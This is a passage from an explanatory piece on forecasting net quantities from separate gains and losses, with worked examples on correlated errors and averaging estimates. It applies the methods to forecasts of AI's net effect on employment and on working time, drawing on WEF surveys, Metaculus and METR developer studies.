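| 0.8 | 6.2 | 79% | −3 to 13 |
| 0.95 | 3.1 | 95% | 1 to 9 |

The best estimate is 5 in every row, but someone deciding whether to lend the shop money would treat the top and bottom rows very differently. A forecaster who reports only the 5, or who gives ranges for the parts without a correlation, leaves out information the lender needs.

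The same calculation gives the chance of a negative net. If someone expects next year's British migration to match the figures for the year to June 2026, with unrelated errors of 5 percent in each of arrivals and departures, the chance of negative net migration is about 6 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 1 percent, and at −0.5 it is about 10 percent. Errors of 5 percent may be too small for a forecast a year ahead. With unrelated errors of 10 percent, the chance is 22 percent.

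A simulation gives the same answers and also works when a part is skewed. In a spreadsheet, the formula NORM.S.INV(RAND()) draws a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each row needs two of these draws, a and b, and then

gains = 100 + 10a

losses = 95 + 9.5 × (ρa + √(1 − ρ²) × b)

The errors in gains and losses have a correlation of ρ because both depend on a. If ρ is 0.8, then √(1 − ρ²) is 0.6. When a is 1 and b is −0.5, gains are 110, losses are 95 + 9.5 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 99.75, and the net is 10.25.

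The forecaster copies the row 10,000 times. The share of rows with a positive net is the estimated chance that the net will be positive, and the 10th and 90th percentiles of the net column give the 80 percent range. With 10,000 rows the estimated chance will usually be within a percentage point of the true 79 percent, but with 100 rows it could easily be off by four or five points. To make the gains lognormal, as in the earlier example, the forecaster replaces the first formula with 100 × e^(0.5a).

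### Judging how the errors move together

Few forecasters could say what the correlation between their errors is, but many could answer a question about what they would expect if they turned out to be wrong. For the shop, the question might be: "If revenue turned out to be 110 instead of 100, what would you then expect costs to be?" An owner who says 101 has raised the forecast of costs by 6, which is 0.63 of its standard deviation of 9.5. The surprise in revenue was one standard deviation. The implied correlation is

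ρ = (change in expected losses / σL) / (surprise in gains / σG) = 0.63 / 1 = 0.63

Asking the question the other way round checks the owner's first answer. If costs turned out one standard deviation higher than expected, at 104.5, a correlation of 0.63 implies that revenue should be about 106. If the owner says 102, the implied correlation is only 0.2, which is inconsistent with the first answer. The owner may have been thinking of busy months in the first case and of a rise in the price of stock in the second. Both can happen, so the best figure is probably between 0.2 and 0.63.

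Some people find it easier to estimate a chance than a correlation. The forecaster can ask how likely losses are to be above their median, given that gains are above theirs. If that chance is p and the errors are normal, the correlation is sin(180° × (p − 0.5)). A chance of 50 percent gives a correlation of 0, 60 percent gives 0.31, 70 percent gives 0.59, and 80 percent gives 0.81.

The question has to be about forecast errors, such as whether a shop's costs were also higher than forecast in the years when its revenue was. Over ten years, a growing shop's revenue and costs may have a correlation of 0.99 simply because both rose every year. The owner has already included that expected growth in both forecasts, so the correlation is little evidence of whether the errors will move together.

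A forecaster who has kept past forecasts can calculate the correlation between the errors directly. In the gym example, the errors in the forecasts of joiners and leavers over five years have a correlation of 0.95. Five years is a short record, so it is sensible to use a somewhat lower figure for the next forecast. Someone who can't settle on a figure can work out the net at both ends of the plausible range. For the shop, correlations between 0 and 0.8 give a 64 to 79 percent chance that the net will be positive, which may be precise enough for the decision.

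### Comparing and averaging the two estimates

Suppose the direct estimate of the net is 12, with a standard deviation of 10, and the split estimate is 5, with a standard deviation of 13.8 because the errors in its parts are unrelated. If the errors in the two estimates are also unrelated to each other, the typical gap between the estimates is the square root of 10² + 13.8², or about 17, so a gap of 7 is no reason for concern. A gap of 35 would suggest that one of the estimates contains a mistake.

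Even a small gap is worth investigating. The owner might have based the 12 on last year's profit and forgotten that the rent has gone up, or left a new customer out of the revenue forecast. The owner should correct either mistake before averaging, because combining a sound estimate with one that omits a rent rise of 6 would leave half of the mistake in the answer.

If no mistake turns up, the forecaster can average the two, giving more weight to the more precise one. The usual method is to weight each estimate by 1 divided by its variance. The weights are 1/100 = 0.0100 for the direct estimate and 1/190.25 = 0.0053 for the split estimate, which is 66 and 34 percent of the total. The combined estimate is

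0.66 × 12 + 0.34 × 5 = 9.6

The variance of the combined estimate is 65.6, which is 1 divided by the sum of the weights. Its standard deviation is therefore 8.1, lower than that of either estimate alone.

This standard deviation is almost certainly too low. The formula assumes that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but the same person made both, with the same knowledge of the shop and probably the same view of the economy. If the owner doesn't know that a competitor is about to open across the street, both estimates will be too high. The table shows how the combined estimate's true standard deviation changes with r, the correlation between the errors in the direct and split estimates, with the weights still at 66 and 34 percent.

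| Correlation r between the two estimates' errors | True standard deviation of the combined estimate | Chance that net is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 10.7 | 81% |

At a correlation of 0.8, averaging makes the forecast slightly worse than the direct estimate alone, which has a standard deviation of 10. The best weights also depend on the correlation, r. When r is 0.5, the direct estimate should get 80 percent of the weight, which gives a combined estimate of 10.6. The split estimate adds nothing once r reaches 10/13.8, or about 0.72. Below that, it should get some weight even though it is less precise.

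In practice the forecaster has guessed both standard deviations, so elaborate weights may not be worth the trouble. A simple average of 12 and 5 is 8.5. If the errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of that average is also 8.5, slightly higher than the 8.1 from the ideal weights.

Inverse-variance weights also don't account for bias. If the owner suspects that their direct estimates are biased by about 8 but doesn't know in which direction, they can add 8² to the variance. The direct estimate's weight then falls to 54 percent, and the combined estimate is 8.8. If they know the direction, they should correct the estimate before averaging. Correcting it is likely to matter when performance pay has made the forecaster optimistic, since optimism can both raise the estimate of gains and lower the estimate of losses.

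Research on combining forecasts supports averaging. A review by Armstrong and colleagues found that combining forecasts made by different methods reduced error by 18 percent on average across 16 comparisons, and combining independent judges' forecasts reduced it by 12 percent across 10. One person's direct and split estimates use different methods but are not independent, so averaging them probably reduces error by less.

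In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) studied a method they call dialectical bootstrapping. A person makes an estimate, assumes that it is wrong, thinks about why, makes a second estimate from that new point of view, and averages the two. The average tended to be more accurate than the first estimate. The method depends on the second estimate using somewhat different knowledge, because averaging two estimates with the same error leaves that error unchanged.

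Splitting a net quantity into gains and losses is one way to bring in different knowledge. Someone who guesses from memory that they have £400 to spare, then works through their bills and payslips, has used two sources, whereas guessing the total twice in five minutes would mostly use one. The forecaster should not adjust the parts to bring the split estimate closer to the direct one before averaging, since that would make their errors more alike.

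After averaging, the parts no longer match the net. The shop's net forecast is 9.6, but its forecasts of gains and losses still give 100 − 95 = 5. If the forecaster has to publish all three figures, they can divide the difference of 4.6 between the parts in proportion to their error variances, as long as the errors in the parts are unrelated. The variance is 100 for gains and 90.25 for losses, so gains rise by 2.4 and losses fall by 2.2. The published figures are then 102.4 − 92.8 = 9.6. The part with the larger error variance moves more because it is more likely to be wrong.

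## Forecasting AI's net effect on jobs and working time

AI's net effect on employment is the number of jobs it creates minus the number it displaces. Its net effect on working time is the time it saves minus the time people spend prompting it, checking its work and repairing its mistakes. For a decade, forecasters have published separate figures for jobs created and jobs displaced, but for working time they have mostly asked for the net effect.

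### What employers expect

The best-known figures on jobs come from the World Economic Forum, which regularly surveys large employers. For *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), it asked more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers what they expected up to 2032. Scaled up to a much larger workforce, their answers imply 217 million jobs created and 128 million displaced, a net gain of 89 million, according to Gibson (2026) in *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs*. The table compares this forecast with those from four earlier editions, each looking about five years ahead, in millions of jobs.

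| Edition | Created | Displaced | Net | Gross-to-net ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 7.1 | −5.1 | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 97 | 85 | +12 | 15 |
| 2023 | 69 | 83 | −14 | 11 |
| 2025 | 170 | 92 | +78 | 3.4 |
| 2027 | 217 | 128 | +89 | 3.9 |

The net changed sign three times across these five editions, partly because of how the World Economic Forum turns employers' answers into totals. For *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), each of 1,043 companies named the roles it expected to grow, shrink or stay the same, and estimated by how much. The Forum averaged the answers for each role and multiplied the average by the number of people in that role worldwide, using data from the International Labour Organization.

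Suppose 50 employers expect a role to grow by 20 percent, 30 expect it to shrink by 30 percent and 20 expect no change. If the role makes up the same share of staff at each employer, the average expected change is 0.5 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 1 percent. If 40 million people do that job, the forecast is 400,000 more jobs.

The companies in the 2025 edition employed 14.1 million people, and the totals cover 1.18 billion, so each of their employees represents about 84 workers. The survey targeted companies with at least 500 employees and left out small firms and informal work. A large company may well expect to grow by taking customers from small ones, and some of the jobs it creates would then replace jobs the survey didn't count.

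A single role can also change the total substantially. Farmworkers accounted for 35 million of the 78 million net new jobs in the 2025 edition. More than 200 million people are farmworkers, so changing their expected growth by five percentage points moves the net by 10 million. In the 2027 edition, the expected increase in farmworkers was only 12 million, according to the Chinese financial news report *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (CFi.CN, 2026).

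In 2020 the sign of the net forecast depended on how shares of the workforce were converted into numbers of jobs. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020) reports that employers expected increasingly redundant roles to shrink from 15.4 to 9 percent of their workforce, a fall of 6.4 points, and emerging roles to grow from 7.8 to 13.5 percent, a rise of 5.7 points. That is a net decline of 0.7 points, but the published totals were 85 million jobs displaced and 97 million created, a net gain of 12 million. If a point had represented the same number of jobs on both sides, the 5.7-point rise would have come to about 76 million jobs, and the net to a loss of about 9 million.

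### How far the latest net could be off

The 2027 figures have a gross-to-net ratio of 3.9, which is fairly low. If the errors in jobs created and jobs displaced are 10 percent each and unrelated, the net of 89 million has an error of about 25 million, or 28 percent. The true net would be zero if employers were wrong by about 26 percent in both estimates, in opposite directions.

Errors of that size are quite possible, because the figures have changed by more than that between editions. The World Economic Forum's *The future of jobs in the age of AI, sustainability and deglobalization* (2023) covered 673 million workers and forecast that jobs created would equal about 10 percent of that total and jobs displaced about 12 percent. Two years later the shares were about 14 and 8 percent, so the first had risen by two-fifths and the second had fallen by more than a third. Some of that could be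 a real change in employers' plans, and some could be the result of covering nearly twice as many workers.

These totals also include aging populations, trade restrictions, the green transition and everything else that employers expect to change their workforce. For AI alone, the gains and losses are much smaller and much closer together. The 2025 edition projected that AI and information processing would create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. According to CFi.CN, the 2027 edition projects that AI will create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million, a net gain of about 0.4 million. (The gross figures are rounded to the nearest million, which is why they don't subtract to 0.4.) Gains and losses together are about 90 times the net gain.

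If the estimates of gains and losses have unrelated errors of 10 percent each, the estimate of AI's net effect has an error of about 2.6 million jobs, more than six times the forecast itself. The true figure then has about a 56 percent chance of being positive, so the survey gives almost no evidence about whether AI will add or remove jobs overall. It does suggest that employers expect AI to add or remove a total of 37 million jobs, up from 20 million two years earlier.

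### Panels that forecast the total

Other forecasters estimate total employment, or something close to it, without estimating gains and losses separately. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about the US labor force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records.

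The median respondent in every group expected a small decline in participation by 2030, about what demographic change would cause anyway. The median economist forecast a fall of 1.6 percent over five years, according to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*. Respondents also gave forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, experts expected participation to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed roughly half of the fall, equivalent to about 10 million jobs, to AI.

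Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. If it doesn't happen, nobody can score the forecasts that depended on it. Those forecasts matter because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Labor force participation is also an incomplete measure of employment, because someone who loses a job to AI and keeps looking for another is still in the labor force.

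Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects direct forecasts of the percentage change in US employment from 2025. One forecaster describes taking the employment trend line for 2027 and lowering it slightly, which is a direct estimate adjusted by judgment. The site's median forecasts have been between 0 and +1 percent for 2027 and between −2 and −4 percent for 2035, depending on the date of the forecast. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* contrasts a decline of about 3 percent by 2035 with official projections of about 3 percent growth. The gap is nearly 10 million jobs, out of roughly 160 million.

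The Metaculus forecasters are also very unsure. For 2027, the middle half of the forecast runs from −2.3 to +1.8 percent, and for 2035 from −11.3 to +4.5 percent. Metaculus collected only 46 forecasts for 2027 and 61 for 2035.

Gross and net figures are easy to confuse when they are about the same size. In *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs, with a range of 6 to 16 million. That is close to the 10 million jobs in the rapid scenario. But McKinsey's figure is gross, and McKinsey expects that the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. The 10 million is net of whatever new work people find.

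### Why nobody can score the parts

Official US statistics record how many people have jobs, how many are hired and how many leave their jobs, but not how many jobs AI created or destroyed, because that depends on how many there would have been without AI. A company that cuts 50 support staff may blame AI even though its sales also fell. If a bakery opens because AI made its bookkeeping affordable, it may add three jobs that nobody attributes to AI. Companies tend to explain cuts but usually don't explain new jobs, so a count based on announcements will probably be too pessimistic.

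Economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs even for past years. Karger and colleagues describe a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar falls among young workers in Denmark, but these were not linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. The data also have gaps. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* argues that jobs created by new technology can be hard to capture in standard statistics.

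So forecasters of jobs created or displaced by AI get no feedback. They can't run a hold-out test, or find out whether they tend to overestimate one side or whether their errors on the two sides move together. The periods covered by the 2016 and 2020 editions are over, but there is still no official figure to compare with the 2016 forecast of 7.1 million jobs lost or the 2020 forecast of 97 million created.

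A forecaster can avoid the problem by splitting the change in employment into hires (people who join employers) and separations (people who leave them). Official statistics cover both, though neither isolates the effect of AI. The forecaster can then use their view of AI to judge whether to expect fewer hires or more separations.

### Jobs that disappear without layoffs

Watching for layoffs, as people who worry about AI and jobs often do, can miss most of the change, according to evidence published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. As *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports, they found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 growth path implies, about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by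 about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to weak hiring rather than layoffs, with people "not being hired in the first place."

Imagine a company with 1,000 office staff, of whom 150 leave every year to retire or take other jobs. It used to hire 160 people a year and grow by 10. Now it hires 130 and shrinks by 20. It laid off nobody in either year, so a forecaster who counted only layoffs would see no change, even though a drop in gains, from lower hiring, has left the company with 30 fewer people than it would have had.

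The 1.5 million is the difference between two much larger numbers, with a gross-to-net ratio of about 44. If the growth path were 1 percent lower, the shortfall would be about 1.2 million. The researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The figure is good evidence that white-collar hiring has been weak, but much weaker evidence of how many jobs have been lost to AI.

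### A forecast worked in full

The question "Will US white-collar employment be higher in November 2027 than in November 2026?" can be resolved only if it specifies which industries count as white-collar and which official release settles it. The figures for both months should come from the same release, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its data.

The direct estimate is a loss of 200,000 jobs a year, based on a fall of 700,000 in about three and a half years. If April 2023 was the peak, this average slightly overstates the decline, because any count that starts at a peak shows a decline. A forecaster with the full series would use the year-to-year changes to measure the random error. If that error is 400,000, or 1.3 percent of white-collar jobs, the chance of a rise is 31 percent.

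The split estimate can use the hires and separations that the bureau publishes by industry every month. This example uses illustrative round numbers, which a real forecast would replace with the bureau's latest figures. Over the past year, employers hired 9.8 million white-collar workers and 10.0 million left, which matches the average fall of 200,000. The gross-to-net ratio is 19.8 / 0.2 = 99. If the estimates of hires and separations had unrelated errors of 5 percent each, the net would have an error of about 700,000, which would make the split useless.

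Next year's hires will probably be lower. Irwin and Brown report that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, while the share barely changed in the economy as a whole. Suppose the forecaster expects hires to fall by 2 percent, to 9.6 million. Separations should fall too, say to 9.85 million, since the workforce is smaller and people quit less when there are fewer jobs to go to. Subtracting separations from hires gives a split estimate of −250,000.

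The errors in the two parts should be strongly correlated. Someone who moves from one bank to another counts as both a separation and a hire, so a mistake about how many people will change employers cancels out of the net. To estimate the correlation, the forecaster asks how far separations would exceed their forecast if hires exceeded theirs by one standard deviation, or 480,000. If the answer is 400,000, the implied correlation is 400,000 / 492,500, or 0.81, because one standard deviation for separations is 5 percent, or 492,500. The table gives the result for this and other correlations.

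| Error correlation ρ | Random error of net | Chance that employment rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 688,000 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 435,000 | 28% |
| 0.81 | 300,000 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 218,000 | 13% |

Neither estimate allows for a recession, and the record since April 2023 covers a period of steady growth in the rest of the economy. A simulation is more useful than a formula for adding a recession. In the spreadsheet, a third random number turns 15 percent of the rows into recessions, in which hires fall by another million and separations by another 300,000, because the drop in quits outweighs the rise in layoffs. This lowers the average net change from −250,000 to −355,000. The chance of a net rise drops only from 20 to 17 percent, because most of the rows that become recessions were already negative. The same adjustment lowers the direct estimate's chance of a rise from 31 to 26 percent.

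The two estimates of the net, −200,000 and −250,000, are close, but this is weak confirmation because the assumed flows were chosen to match the same record that produced the direct estimate. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.6, their simple average, −225,000, has a random error of about 314,000, and the chance of a rise, including the risk of recession, is 20 percent.

That is probably too confident, because every spread in the calculation is a guess and people tend to make their ranges too narrow. The Metaculus forecasts for total US employment are a check. Their middle half for 2027 implies a random error of about 3 percent over two years, or about 2.2 percent over one if changes in different years are unrelated. For white-collar jobs, 2.2 percent is 700,000, and a random error that large would make the chance of a rise 37 percent. A forecaster who thinks the Metaculus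 range is too wide for one year, but not absurd, might settle on 25 percent.

The most useful figure to look up before submitting that forecast is the change in white-collar employment over the latest twelve months. If it had fallen by 400,000, both estimates would have to come down, and if it had been flat, the odds would be much closer to even. In a year, the forecaster can also compare the estimates of 9.6 million hires and 9.85 million separations with the official figures and see which estimate was wrong, which isn't possible with a forecast that AI will create 19 million jobs.

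### Time saved and time spent

Suppose fixing a bug takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. With AI, they spend 20 minutes writing code, 5 prompting, 5 waiting, 12 checking the AI's code and 13 repairing it, which is 55 minutes in all. AI has saved 40 minutes of coding and added 35 minutes of other work, so the net saving is 5 minutes and the gross-to-net ratio is 75/5, or 15. A programmer who forgets the checking and repairing would estimate a saving of 30 minutes.

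*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts of AI's net effect on completion time with the measured effect. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. The table gives the forecast and measured effects of allowing AI on completion time.

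| Source | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers were wrong about the direction of AI's effect on their working time, and they were still wrong after doing the work. Yet they forecast the time each task would take fairly well. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They could tell long tasks from short ones, but that skill cancels out when one time is subtracted from the other, which leaves the bias in their comparison.

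The developers therefore did split the net effect into time with AI and time without it, but they did not separately forecast the minutes saved and the minutes spent prompting, waiting, checking and repairing. Becker and colleagues later measured some of those costs by labeling screen recordings. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, but they spent about 9 percent of it reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 percent waiting. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing, cleaning up and waiting would take about 15 of the 119 minutes. The remaining 104 minutes are still more than 100, so the slowdown must also have come from prompting, idle time, or coding that AI did little to shorten.

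The AI tools in that trial are nearly two years old, so the result is weak evidence of how useful today's tools are. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study. With AI, completion time fell by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, but both results were compatible with anything from a clear speedup to a 9 percent slowdown.

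METR considers the second trial an unreliable guide, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were the tasks where they expected AI to save the most time, so the true saving is probably larger than the estimate. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, which makes it hard to measure how long a task took.

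Self-reports are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might spend one hour building an interactive chart with AI that would have taken ten hours by hand. If they would never have built it by hand, AI has added an hour to their work instead of saving nine. Estimates of time saved therefore depend on what people would have done without AI, as do estimates of jobs created.

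One survey asked about both the time AI saves and the time spent checking its output. Foxit, which sells document software, questioned 1,000 desk workers and 400 executives in the US and Britain, and Slashdot reported the results. Executives estimated that AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and that they spent 4 hours 20 minutes verifying its output, a net gain of 16 minutes. Workers estimated that they saved 3.6 hours and spent 3 hours 50 minutes on review, a net loss of 14 minutes. Yet 89 percent of the executives and 79 percent of the workers said AI made them feel more productive.

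The contrast resembles expense neglect in household budgets. But we can't tell from the survey whether the split answers are closer to the truth. If the executives' two estimates each had an independent error of 10 percent, their net figure of 16 minutes would have an error of about 38 minutes. Some people may also have subtracted the time spent checking before they reported the hours saved, in which case it was subtracted twice.

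One way to avoid double counting is to estimate only how long the work would have taken without AI, then subtract the time a person actually spent. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to read records of coding sessions and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results. Its instructions excluded failed tasks, abandoned work and the effort of setting up the AI agents, since an engineer without AI would have done none of these.

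Some published forecasts cover only how much people will use AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expects AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030. Total working time would fall by 1.8 percent if AI cut those hours by a tenth after checking and repairs, but it would not change if checking and repairs took as long as the work AI replaced.

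None of these studies tested whether forecasting gains and losses separately would improve the forecast of time saved. A team could test this with little effort by having half of its developers forecast the net saving on each task, while the other half separately forecast the minutes saved and the minutes spent prompting, waiting, checking and repairing. The team could then time the same kinds of task with and without AI to see which group's forecasts were closer.
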